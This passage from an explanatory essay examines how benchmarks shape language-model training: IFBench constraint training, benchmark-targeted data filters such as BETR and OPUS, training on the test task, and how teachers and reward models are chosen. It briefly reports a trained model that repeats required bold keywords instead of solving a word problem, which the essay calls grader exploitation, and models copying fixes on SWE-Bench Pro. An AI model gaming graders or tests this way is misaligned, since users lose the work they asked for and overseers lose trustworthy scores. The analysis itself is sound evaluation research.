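| Starting version after constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 66.4 |

The paper's introduction gives the new model's IFBench score as 45.9 when comparing it with the released model. Elsewhere, the paper reports 45.9 as a Qwen model's score, so the figure in the introduction is probably a mistake. By either figure, the gain is far larger than chance could explain on 300 prompts.

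At first sight, then, the training carried over very well to new constraints. But some of the new constraints were not very new. Pyatkin and colleagues say that their training and test constraints don't overlap, yet their own lists contain some close matches:

| Practiced in training | Tested in IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Include a palindrome | Include ten palindromes of at least five characters |
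| Copy a span of the prompt, counted in characters | Copy a span of the prompt, counted in words |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three and five times |

The largest gain came on constraints about individual words, where the score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Roughly half of the 13 constraints in that category closely resemble one in the training list. A model that learns to write ten palindromes after training to write one has still improved. IFBench therefore shows that training on some constraints improves performance on similar ones, but leaves open how much it helps with less similar ones.

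### When the constraint replaces the task

The model lost 12.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, more than a third of its original score, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight.

Their own example suggests what went wrong. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears more than once. A recipe that follows this rule can use "add" and "the" only once each, so it will be hard to follow. Many models write a good recipe but break the rule, while models trained on constraints tend to obey the rule and write a worse recipe. Some users would prefer that, but training favors it whatever the user wants, because the program gives no reward for a good recipe.

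In a worse case, the prompt posed a word problem about the price of flowers and also asked for at least 972 words, five uses of the word "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model repeated the five required words in bold, over and over, and never worked out the price. This is grader exploitation, even though the code counted the words and bold marks correctly.

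IFBench can't detect such answers because its programs, like the old test's, check only the constraint, though its new kinds of item are good for detecting narrowing. To look for this problem, Pyatkin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate answers from 1 to 10 against the original request, with the constraint removed. It rated the starting model's answers higher than the trained model's. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model, since a recipe without repeated words looks bizarre to a judge that hasn't been given the rule. AlpacaEval 2 provides more convincing evidence because its requests are ordinary.

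To try to fix the reward, the researchers then had a reward model score the general quality of each answer that passed the program's check. A score above 7, which was about the average, added 1 to the reward, and a lower score subtracted 0.5. An answer that failed the check could not earn the bonus.

The model trained this way scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its score before training. It scored 86.1% on IFEval and about 30% on IFBench, keeping less than half of the IFEval gain and about a quarter of the IFBench gain. One possible reason is that much of the original IFBench gain came from answers nobody would want. But this run also used different training settings, including half as many sampled answers per prompt, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from such answers.

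### IFBench since its release

Pyatkin and colleagues released the 29 training constraints, the checking programs and the training prompts, so developers can now prepare for IFBench much as they did for IFEval. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, reported that the leading score by May 2026 was 82.9%, from xAI's Grok 4.20. Google's recent models scored 77% to 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored 54.3% to 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was roughly tied for second on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

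Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that scores cluster by model family. He attributes this to laboratories investing heavily in coding and tool use, which do little for this kind of instruction following. If he is right, a high score partly reflects a developer's choice to train for it. A low score could mean that a model loses track of the rules or that it puts a readable recipe ahead of an odd request, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

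Public evidence of targeted training comes mainly from open projects. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 14,000 prompts, each with several constraints that Python code can check. Its developers removed prompts that the model already passed more than 80% of the time and those that a teacher model failed four times in a row. They then reported results on IFEval, IFBench and two other instruction-following tests. The model clearly practiced the same kind of task that these tests contain, though not necessarily with IFBench's own constraints. We can only guess whether xAI or Google did anything similar.

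Ai2 wrote in May that IFBench had not saturated and was a regular part of the Intelligence Index. By June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) had published a new version of the index that left out IFBench and gave half the weight to three tests of AI agents. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists the nine tests in the current version, and IFBench is not among them either. The company still reports IFBench scores on a separate page. Developers now have one less reason to train for the test, which could make its scores more informative if they keep reporting them.

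### Retiring a benchmark

Developers can also stop using a test, as OpenAI did in February 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs for coding models to fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that 59.4% of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had often failed, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. The second is leakage, since every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Retiring a test keeps its score from guiding further decisions, but a replacement from the same kind of source may have the same faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July after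 estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The research group Epoch AI has instead kept its page describing SWE-bench Verified and labeled the test "Flawed".

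## Web text selected for its likeness to benchmark questions

A developer who trains a model on IFEval's constraints knows that they are preparing the model for that kind of test. Benchmarks can also shape a model much earlier, when their scores help the developer decide which web pages to discard from the pretraining data. This influence is easier to miss because the developer only removes pages and adds no test or practice questions.

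### Tuning a filter by its scores

After a developer removes duplicates and obvious junk, a web crawl still contains more text than most training runs can use, so the developer needs a rule for ranking the pages. Developers usually find one through the trial and error already described, training small models on differently filtered text and keeping the rule whose model scores best on the benchmarks.

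DCLM's filter came out of a search like this. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the search selected a fastText classifier, a simple program that scores a page by its words and word pairs. It was trained to distinguish ordinary web text from two sources, the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers. The classifier beat several more elaborate filters, and few people would have guessed that those two sources were the ones to imitate.

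FineWeb-Edu, another widely used dataset, selects for quality with a classifier that ranks pages by their estimated educational value. Educational pages suit some tests better than others. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which compares a newer method with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, names HellaSwag as a benchmark for which general quality filters work poorly. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how a description of an everyday scene continues, and textbooks contain few such descriptions.

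Choosing a data filter by trial and error takes a lot of compute because the trial models have to be large enough for their scores to differ. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, models with a billion parameters often do no better than guessing, so researchers can't use their scores to distinguish a good filter from a bad one.

### Choosing websites from a public leaderboard

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, avoided the trial runs by using models that other people had already trained. They took 90 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which had published benchmark scores for all of them, and measured each model's loss (how badly it predicts the text) on pages from tens of thousands of web domains. A domain goes into the training data if the models that predict its pages well also tend to do well on the benchmark.

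For each domain j, they compute

γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) × (rankⱼ(k) − rankⱼ(l)),

where the sum runs over pairs of models k and l, y is a model's error rate on the benchmark, and rankⱼ is its place when the models are ordered from lowest to highest loss on that domain.

Suppose three models have error rates of 30%, 40% and 50%. On a science site their losses rank 1, 2 and 3, the same order as their errors. With each pair of models counted once, the site's γ is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. On a shopping site the same models rank 3, 1 and 2, so γ is −2 − 1 + 1 = −2. The method therefore takes the science site first and continues through the domains in descending order of γ, using every page of each domain once, until it has enough text. The developer then trains a fastText classifier to recognize the selected text and can use it to filter individual pages.

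Thrush and colleagues trained new models on the selected text, because a correlation among finished models doesn't guarantee that training on a site will help. At 160 million parameters, their method beat an older automatic selector on all eight benchmarks and matched DCLM's hand-built classifier. They then preregistered larger tests, with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 22 benchmarks. Their method beat DCLM's classifier when both started from DCLM's lightly filtered pool, but the two had similar results when they started from text that DCLM's team had already filtered heavily.

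The method doesn't show why models that predict a site's text well also score highly. If some of the 90 models had trained on pages with copies of the benchmark questions, they would do unusually well at both predicting those pages and answering the questions, and the site would move up the list. Thrush and colleagues don't report that this happened, but a leaderboard score inflated this way could affect the training data of a model whose developer never looked at the test.

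### BETR: aiming at the benchmarks openly

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a paper from Apple, introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects pretraining text for its likeness to benchmark questions. The rationale is that if benchmarks already guide every filter, it would be informative to target them directly.

1. Collect example questions from the chosen benchmarks. Many benchmarks come with a training set as well as a test set, and BETR uses the training questions. With ten benchmarks, this gave more than 14,000.
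2. Draw a sample of ten million web documents, less than 0.1% of the pool. An embedding model turns each question and each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. For each question, rank all ten million documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
4. Train a fastText classifier to tell the top 10% of these documents from the rest.
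5. Run the classifier over the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of the text.

Selecting documents by their best rank produced a model that scored 62.2% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 58.2% when documents were scored by their average relevance. A page about unblocking a sink may closely match one question about household repairs and have nothing to do with the other 14,000, so an average would give it a low score.

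A document makes the top 10% only if it is among the 200 or so, out of ten million, that are closest to at least one question. Even the highest-ranked documents score only about 0.5 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the selected pages are not copies of the questions.

### A lead that disappeared on other tests

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained more than 500 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, on differently filtered text. They fitted curves showing how accuracy rises with computing power, then compared the computing required with each filter to reach the same accuracy. A filter that requires half as much as another has a compute multiplier of 2.

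BETR's multiplier over DCLM's filter was 1.8 on DCLM's pool of web text. On a second pool, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, it was 2.5 over DCLM's filter and 2.8 over Nvidia's own high-quality selection. These are very large savings for a method that only changes which pages a model is trained on. But they were measured on the ten benchmarks whose training questions BETR had used, a group called Core that includes MMLU, HellaSwag, the science test ARC and the quiz TriviaQA.

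They therefore assembled 39 other benchmarks, called Noncore, and trained larger models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers count text. One version of BETR targeted the ten Core benchmarks and another targeted the 39. These are the average scores:

| Filter | Core, DCLM pool | Noncore, DCLM pool | Core, Nemotron-CC | Noncore, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
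| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR, targeting Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR, targeting Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On DCLM's pool, BETR targeted at Core scored 1.7 points higher than DCLM-Baseline on the Core tests and 2.1 points lower on the others (Noncore). The Core lead is unlikely to be luck, because when the researchers repeated one smaller training run ten times, the Core average had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. They give no such figure for Noncore, but the two filters switched order between Core and Noncore on both pools.

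How narrow the gain was depends on the comparison. DCLM-Baseline has an advantage on the 39 tests because they come from the evaluation suite that DCLM's own team put together and may well have influenced its filter. Unfiltered text is a more neutral comparison. On DCLM's pool, targeting Core gained 3.2 points over unfiltered text on the ten targeted tests and nothing on the other 39, so the gain looks entirely narrow. On Nemotron-CC, it gained 2.6 points on the targeted tests and 3.5 on the others, so the filter did produce a better general model, though a filter with a different aim did better still.

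The weakest results were in subjects that the target benchmarks left out. None of the ten Core benchmarks is devoted to mathematics or formal logic, whereas 15 of the 39 Noncore benchmarks test arithmetic, logic puzzles or similar problems. On DCLM's pool, the model trained for Core averaged 20.8% on those 15, below both DCLM-Baseline's 23.4% and the 22.5% for unfiltered text. These 15 tests account for nearly half of the model's shortfall against DCLM-Baseline on Noncore.

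A developer who looked only at the ten familiar benchmarks would therefore have chosen the filter that suits them best, though it is probably wrong for a general model. The researchers cite Goodhart's law and add that ordinary filter tuning targets similar benchmarks less directly, so BETR may show what such tuning eventually leads to.

### One benchmark at a time

The narrowing is much plainer when BETR targets a single benchmark. The researchers did this for each of the ten, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens each time. The table gives a selection of the results, with each row a different choice of text:

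| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |
| No filter | 56.1 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 |

Each model's score on the benchmark its text was chosen for was the best or within a fraction of a point of the best, but scores on other benchmarks often fell sharply. Selecting text for HellaSwag raised that score by 5.4 points over unfiltered text but lowered the TriviaQA score from 33.7 to 15.6. Five of the ten models trained on text chosen for a single benchmark had a lower average score than the model trained on unfiltered text.

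The trade-off resembles reallocation in teaching because training uses a fixed amount of text, so each page about an everyday scene replaces one that might have contained a quiz answer. Scores on related tests rise together for the same reason. WinoGrande, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, and Lambada, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, both test ordinary language, and text chosen for WinoGrande gave the best Lambada score. Text chosen for ARC's easy questions also improved scores on harder science questions and on MMLU.

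### What a broader target can do

If targeting narrowly makes a model narrow, a developer might target many benchmarks at once. One version of BETR targeted the 39 Noncore tests, so its score on Core, which it did not target, is a fair test of this idea. On DCLM's pool, it scored 65.0 on Core, about the same as DCLM-Baseline's 64.8. Its 46.4 on the Noncore tests is less impressive because it targeted them.

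In smaller runs, Core scores stayed flat as the target grew from one Noncore benchmark to five, then rose steadily as it grew to 39. Even with 39 benchmarks, the larger model trained on the selected text scored lower on PIQA and HellaSwag than it did with unfiltered text. It scored 79.4% instead of 80.7% on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of everyday objects, and 58.3% instead of 60.5% on HellaSwag.

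Developers have reason to trust benchmark scores over their own taste when choosing training data. When the Apple researchers used BETR to find pages resembling questions from 39 benchmarks, the model averaged 60.9% on Core. Pages resembling Wikipedia articles gave 55.9%, about the same as no filter, and pages resembling code from GitHub gave 52.3%. Pages resembling a collection of mathematics exercises did nearly as well as the benchmark selection, at 60.4%.

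Good filters can also keep largely different sets of pages. The documents kept by DCLM-Baseline and the broad version of BETR overlapped by only 32%, yet the resulting models did almost equally well on both groups of tests. The two versions of BETR overlapped more, at 47%, but produced models with different strengths.

Larger models may suffer less from this because they benefit from lighter filtering. On Nemotron-CC, the best share of text to keep grew roughly with the fourth root of the computing power used in training, so a run with 10,000 times the computing power should keep about ten times the share. Of the rates tried, 3% was best for small runs and 30% for the largest. The researchers suggest that light filtering with a broad target could remove the conflict between specialized and general models, but they haven't shown this. On DCLM's pool, the best share grew more slowly. The researchers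 also didn't check whether the differences persist after post-training, and they tested only English text without code.

### Why removing test questions doesn't help

The standard defense against leakage is decontamination, in which a developer searches the training text for passages from the test and deletes them. The Apple researchers searched DCLM's pool for runs of 8 to 13 words that also appeared in the Core tests and deleted each match, along with up to 200 characters on either side.

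Decontamination barely changed the model's score on Core, which was 62.3% with it and 62.5% without it. The model scored 62.3% when BETR used the benchmarks' training questions as targets and 62.4% when it used the test questions themselves. Both differences are within the noise.

BETR uses a question only to find similar pages. A benchmark's training and test questions cover the same subjects in the same style, so they select much the same pages. Even if a developer keeps every test question out of the filter and the training text, the test will still influence the model just as much.

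The gain does not come from memorization, which is reassuring, but this also means that neither a leakage check nor a newly written batch of similar questions would reveal the narrowing. Detecting it took 39 different tests.

### Steering the data at every step

BETR filters the text once, before training starts, but some methods from 2026 use a benchmark throughout training. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) scores small batches of candidate text at every step and trains the model on the most useful ones. Most of the team worked at universities, and the lead author was an intern with Alibaba's Qwen team.

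They first build a target set from 30 million tokens of ordinary web text, choosing the documents most similar to questions from the benchmarks' validation sets. At each step, a candidate text z gets the score

U(z) = η × ⟨u, g⟩ − η² × ⟨u, G⟩.

Here u is the direction in which training on z would push the model's parameters, g is the direction that would most quickly improve its predictions on the target set, and G is the sum of the pushes from texts already chosen for this step. The angle brackets measure how closely two directions align, and η is the size of the training step. A text scores well if it should improve predictions on the target set without duplicating the effect of the texts already chosen. Because g is a noisy estimate, OPUS then picks texts at random, with better odds for higher scores.

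The full procedure adds only 4.7% to the computation. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.2 points over random selection across ten benchmarks, all of which helped define the target set. The gains are uneven. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and the Muon optimizer, random selection scored 40.29% and OPUS 41.75%. About 80% of that difference comes from one test, WSC, where the score rose from 36.54% to 48.08%. WSC offers two answers to each question, so guessing would score about 50%. The percentages fit a test of 104 questions, which would make the gain 12 questions. On the other nine benchmarks, the average gain was about a third of a point.

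With the smaller GPT-2 Large and the more common AdamW optimizer, OPUS gained 2.1 points over random selection and improved on nine of the ten benchmarks. WSC contributed little to the gain. This result is better evidence that the method works, at least on the benchmarks it targets.

Wang and colleagues keep six tests out of the target set to check generalization. These cover reading comprehension, story endings, language inference and a group of harder reasoning problems. This is better than reporting only the targeted scores, but some of the six closely resemble the targets. Choosing the right ending for a short story is much like HellaSwag, and the inference tests resemble ANLI, both of which are targets. None of the six is devoted to mathematics, where BETR's Core version did worst. The six can show whether a gain carries over to similar tasks, but they may miss losses in subjects outside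 the target set.

Gains can also carry over better from one group of benchmarks to another than in the reverse direction. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) selects text whose vocabulary matches one group of benchmarks, then tests the model on another group. Text chosen for a group of seven tests raised scores on a different group of three about as much as text chosen for those three, but text chosen for the three brought no comparable benefit on the seven. The paper describes its gains on targeted tests as an upper bound, because the text was filtered with those tests already known. The same description would suit most results in this field, including the average gain of 4.9% over random selection that *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* reports on its own target benchmarks.

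Targeting also stops helping when the available text already matches the target. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) tested several selection methods on a pool of mathematical web pages. The target was more text from the same collection. Training on the full pool gave an average score of 17.2% on eight mathematics and science benchmarks, while the selection methods gave 14.3% to 17.5%. This fits the idea that targeted selection works by changing the mix of text a model trains on, which would leave little to gain when the mix is already right.

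### Newer models that had practiced

The comparisons so far have involved models that differ only in how a developer chose their text. Models on a public leaderboard differ in many other ways, and nobody outside the companies knows how much each model was prepared for the benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tries to estimate how much this preparation distorts the results. Training on the test task, as the paper uses the term, does not include training on the test items themselves. One form of it is a data mixture tuned to benchmarks, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. Other developers added instructions with answers to their pretraining text, or rewrote some of it as questions and answers.

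They collected 56 base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Technical reports had begun to mention such practices in late 2023, so they divided the models at November of that year. They then fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N,

where r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power.

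The newer models' advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Either they had learned more from the same amount of computing, or they had been better prepared for these tests.

To find out, the team gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly, including some that had scored no better than guessing, while newer ones improved much less. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

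Equal scores after equal practice don't prove that practice caused the original gap, but further experiments support that explanation. Fine-tuned copies of older models outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the gap between older and newer models. Fine-tuning both groups further on the same task data closed the gap.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. MMLU lists four answers labeled A to D, and the model replies with a letter. In the other common format, cloze, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format. Rewriting the same questions in MMLU's style put newer models ahead by 11 to 12 points, and converting MMLU to the cloze format almost eliminated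 their lead on it.

Memorized test questions can't easily explain this, since the questions were the same in both formats. Newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more. Filter tuning also seems to have been a minor cause of the gap in this group of models. ARC and HellaSwag are among the benchmarks that filter developers use most, so heavy tuning should have raised those scores in the cloze format too.

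The mathematics result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 problems teaches a model some mathematics. A newer model that could already solve such problems had a real ability that the older one lacked. Giving both models the same training shows that the older one can acquire this ability with little additional training, but it doesn't show that the newer model's score was wrong.

The difference still has a large effect on judgments of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the best scores at each level of computing power before and after November 2023. When models were equally prepared, the improvement was about a sixth of what the published scores suggested.

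### Giving every model the same practice

This result led Hardt to propose fine-tuning every model on the same data before testing it, an idea that came up in connection with Chatbot Arena. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) turned the proposal into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*.

In an invented example, model A's pretraining text was books and articles with few multiple-choice questions, while model B's included many. On a test with four options, A scores 30%, barely above guessing, and B scores 55%. After the evaluator fine-tunes both on the same few thousand practice questions, A scores 60% and B scores 57%.

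| | As released | After the same practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 55% | 57% |

Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A person who wants to use one of the models today should choose B. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records should probably choose A, because fine-tuning can easily supply the practice that B has already had. Zhang and colleagues call the quantity in the second column a model's potential, to distinguish it from the model's performance as released.

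Real models show a similar pattern, though less neatly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Pythia, an open model family trained on a curated collection with little test-like material, did no better than guessing on MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining text included instruction data, scored far higher. After equal fine-tuning, the two families had about the same accuracy for a given amount of computing power.

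Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which include tests of language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models matched.

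Agreement between benchmarks was poor for models as released, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.52. Leaving ties aside, this means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order on average. After equal preparation, the average tau rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, tau rose from 0.55, only slightly above average, to 0.84. If their scores had measured mathematical ability and little else, the two tests should have agreed before the models were given equal preparation.

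The benchmark rankings also came to agree more closely with a measure that involves no question answering. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and a collection of scientific papers, all written in 2025, after the models' release. The average agreement between these rankings and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74. For base models, how well a model predicted text before fine-tuning was a good guide to its benchmark rank afterwards, with a tau of 0.78, so the fine-tuning probably reveals differences that already existed between the models.

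A single underlying factor accounts for 86% of the variation in scores after equal preparation, up from 70% before, and this factor rises with the computing power used in pretraining. That makes the agreement between benchmarks a little less surprising, because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and almost any fair test will put the largest above the smallest. Benchmarks may still disagree about two models of similar size and age. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. This was reasonable, but it may have raised the average agreement somewhat.

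Giving models equal practice before testing them should not hide every effect of a benchmark-tuned filter. It removes advantages that a short course of training can supply, such as familiarity with a format. The model trained on text chosen for HellaSwag lost half its TriviaQA score. Its training text presumably lacked many of the facts it was missing, and some practice with quiz questions would not teach them. Giving the BETR models the same fine-tuning would be a good test, since they differ only in the choice of text. It would show how much of the narrowing comes from lost knowledge and how much from lack of practice.

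### Cost and closed models

Preparing every model for every test takes far more computation than running the test. Zhang and colleagues' study, which used three learning rates, needed about 4,400 training runs, even though small models and adjusting only a small number of parameters in each kept the computation down. They argue that evaluators could make up for the extra computation by running fewer benchmarks, because once models are equally prepared, their ranking on one benchmark predicts their rankings on the others fairly well.

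Missing training data is harder to work around. Many new benchmarks come with no training questions. Zhang and colleagues, who considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000, recommend that benchmark builders supply them. The training data doesn't need to match the test closely, at least for multiple-choice questions. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on a general collection of multiple-choice questions was enough to close the gap on ARC and HellaSwag.

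Many commercial models can't be evaluated this way because their providers don't let outsiders fine-tune them easily. Zhang and colleagues reply that "the problem is with the model provider", and that evaluations of this kind would give companies a reason to allow it. Even if they're right, that doesn't help anyone compare those models now. A customer who will use a closed model as released can rely on its published score if the test resembles the customer's own work. But a researcher can't tell from published scores whether a company has found a better way to train models or has only chosen text that suits the test.

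## Choosing teachers and reward models by benchmark rank

Developers also use published scores to choose a model to train another, either as a teacher or as a reward model. Benchmark rank reflects how well a model itself performs, so choosing the highest-ranked candidate requires separate evidence that rank also predicts how well a model trains others.

### A lower-scoring model that taught better

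In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to build training data for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. For each experiment, they generated 31,600 examples, trained the same student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on them, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, as most open projects did, until the last step, when they kept the questions and changed the teacher.

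| Teacher | Student's average, code questions | Student's average, mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

Of the top two, DeepSeek-R1 performed better, beating QwQ-32B by 9% on the coding test CodeElo, 8% on the science test GPQA Diamond and 23% on JEEBench, which uses Indian engineering entrance exams. Yet QwQ-32B's students had average scores 1.9 and 2.6 points higher, with a standard error of about half a point on each average. The team had made all its earlier choices using DeepSeek-R1's answers, which, if anything, should have favored DeepSeek-R1.

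The averages hide differences between subjects. When trained on the mathematics questions, QwQ's student scored 6.8 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's in mathematics but 4 points lower in code. A developer who cared mainly about code would have preferred DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for those questions. Guha and colleagues kept four further benchmarks out of all these decisions, and their finished model beat comparable models on three of them. That is a good sign for the recipe as a whole, but it doesn't test the choice of teacher separately.

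Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had already reported something similar for everyday requests in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They collected answers to the same 100,000 instructions from models in six families, trained five small base models on each set of answers, and compared the students on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard. Larger models were often worse teachers than smaller ones from the same family. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was a better teacher than the 405-billion version, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was a better teacher than the 27-billion version for almost every student.

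Size is only a rough stand-in for benchmark rank. A separate comparison of seven teachers gives more direct evidence against choosing by rank, because GPT-4 came last. Its student averaged 5.7%, compared with 16.2% for Qwen2.5-72B's student and 14.9% for Gemma-2-9b's. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's shorter answers put it at a disadvantage, because GPT models grade both benchmarks and tend to favor longer answers. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-4's student also came last on the AlpacaEval score that corrects for it. But nobody checked the students' answers for accuracy, so the order of the teachers may partly reflect the graders' preferences. The OpenThoughts result is firmer because its benchmarks have right answers.

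### Predicting which teacher will work

The sure way to compare teachers is to train a student with each one, which is expensive. Xu and colleagues tried to predict the outcome with what they call the compatibility-adjusted reward:

CAR = r / (1 + β × L).

Here r is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, and L is the student's average loss on those answers before training, which measures how badly the student predicts them. The constant β, set to 3, controls how much a high loss counts against a teacher. A teacher with good answers therefore ranks lower if they are unlike what the student would write.

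Across the five students, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.889 with the training results. The reward score alone had a correlation of 0.871, so adjusting for compatibility added very little. The choice of reward model mattered much more, because with another well-regarded one the correlation was only 0.566.

Later work puts more weight on the match between teacher and student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared 11 teachers on five students and found that neither a teacher's size nor its reasoning score reliably predicted the student's improvement. DeepSeek-R1 often gave a 3-billion-parameter student little improvement, as could a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter student. The paper's measure of how well a teacher's reasoning suits a given student had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the results. *In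 Good GRACEs* (2025) chooses teachers by how a small sample of their answers would change the student's parameters. Compared with choosing the best-performing teacher, this improved students by 7% on the school mathematics test GSM8K and by 2% on MATH.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers that were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Their accuracy was 58.98% and 58.92%, too close for an accuracy benchmark to distinguish them, but the developers had trained the second to keep its reasoning short. With the second teacher, the student's accuracy fell from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because the student learned to skip steps it still needed.

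Choosing a teacher by its similarity to the student isn't reliable either. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested four more teacher-student pairs after similarity had seemed to matter more than strength, and none produced a clear gain.

Other evidence favors strong teachers. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) advises developers to check first that learning from a teacher helps the student at all. If it does, and the candidate teachers differ substantially, the paper recommends the better performer. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports both patterns in training small models. In pretraining, Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but in post-training the students benefited from the more capable Medium 3.1.

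Benchmark rank is therefore reasonable for shortlisting teachers, but a poor basis for the final choice. Trying a teacher on 31,600 examples takes far fewer resources than choosing the wrong one for the 1.2 million that Guha and colleagues eventually used.

### What the reward-model benchmarks measure

Reward models have their own benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) gives a reward model a prompt and two answers, one better than the other, and counts how often the better answer gets the higher score. The prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety.

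*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, which reduces the risk of leakage. The six domains are factual accuracy, precise instructions (with constraints taken from IFBench), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

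Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained. The researchers consider this a possible sign that other developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

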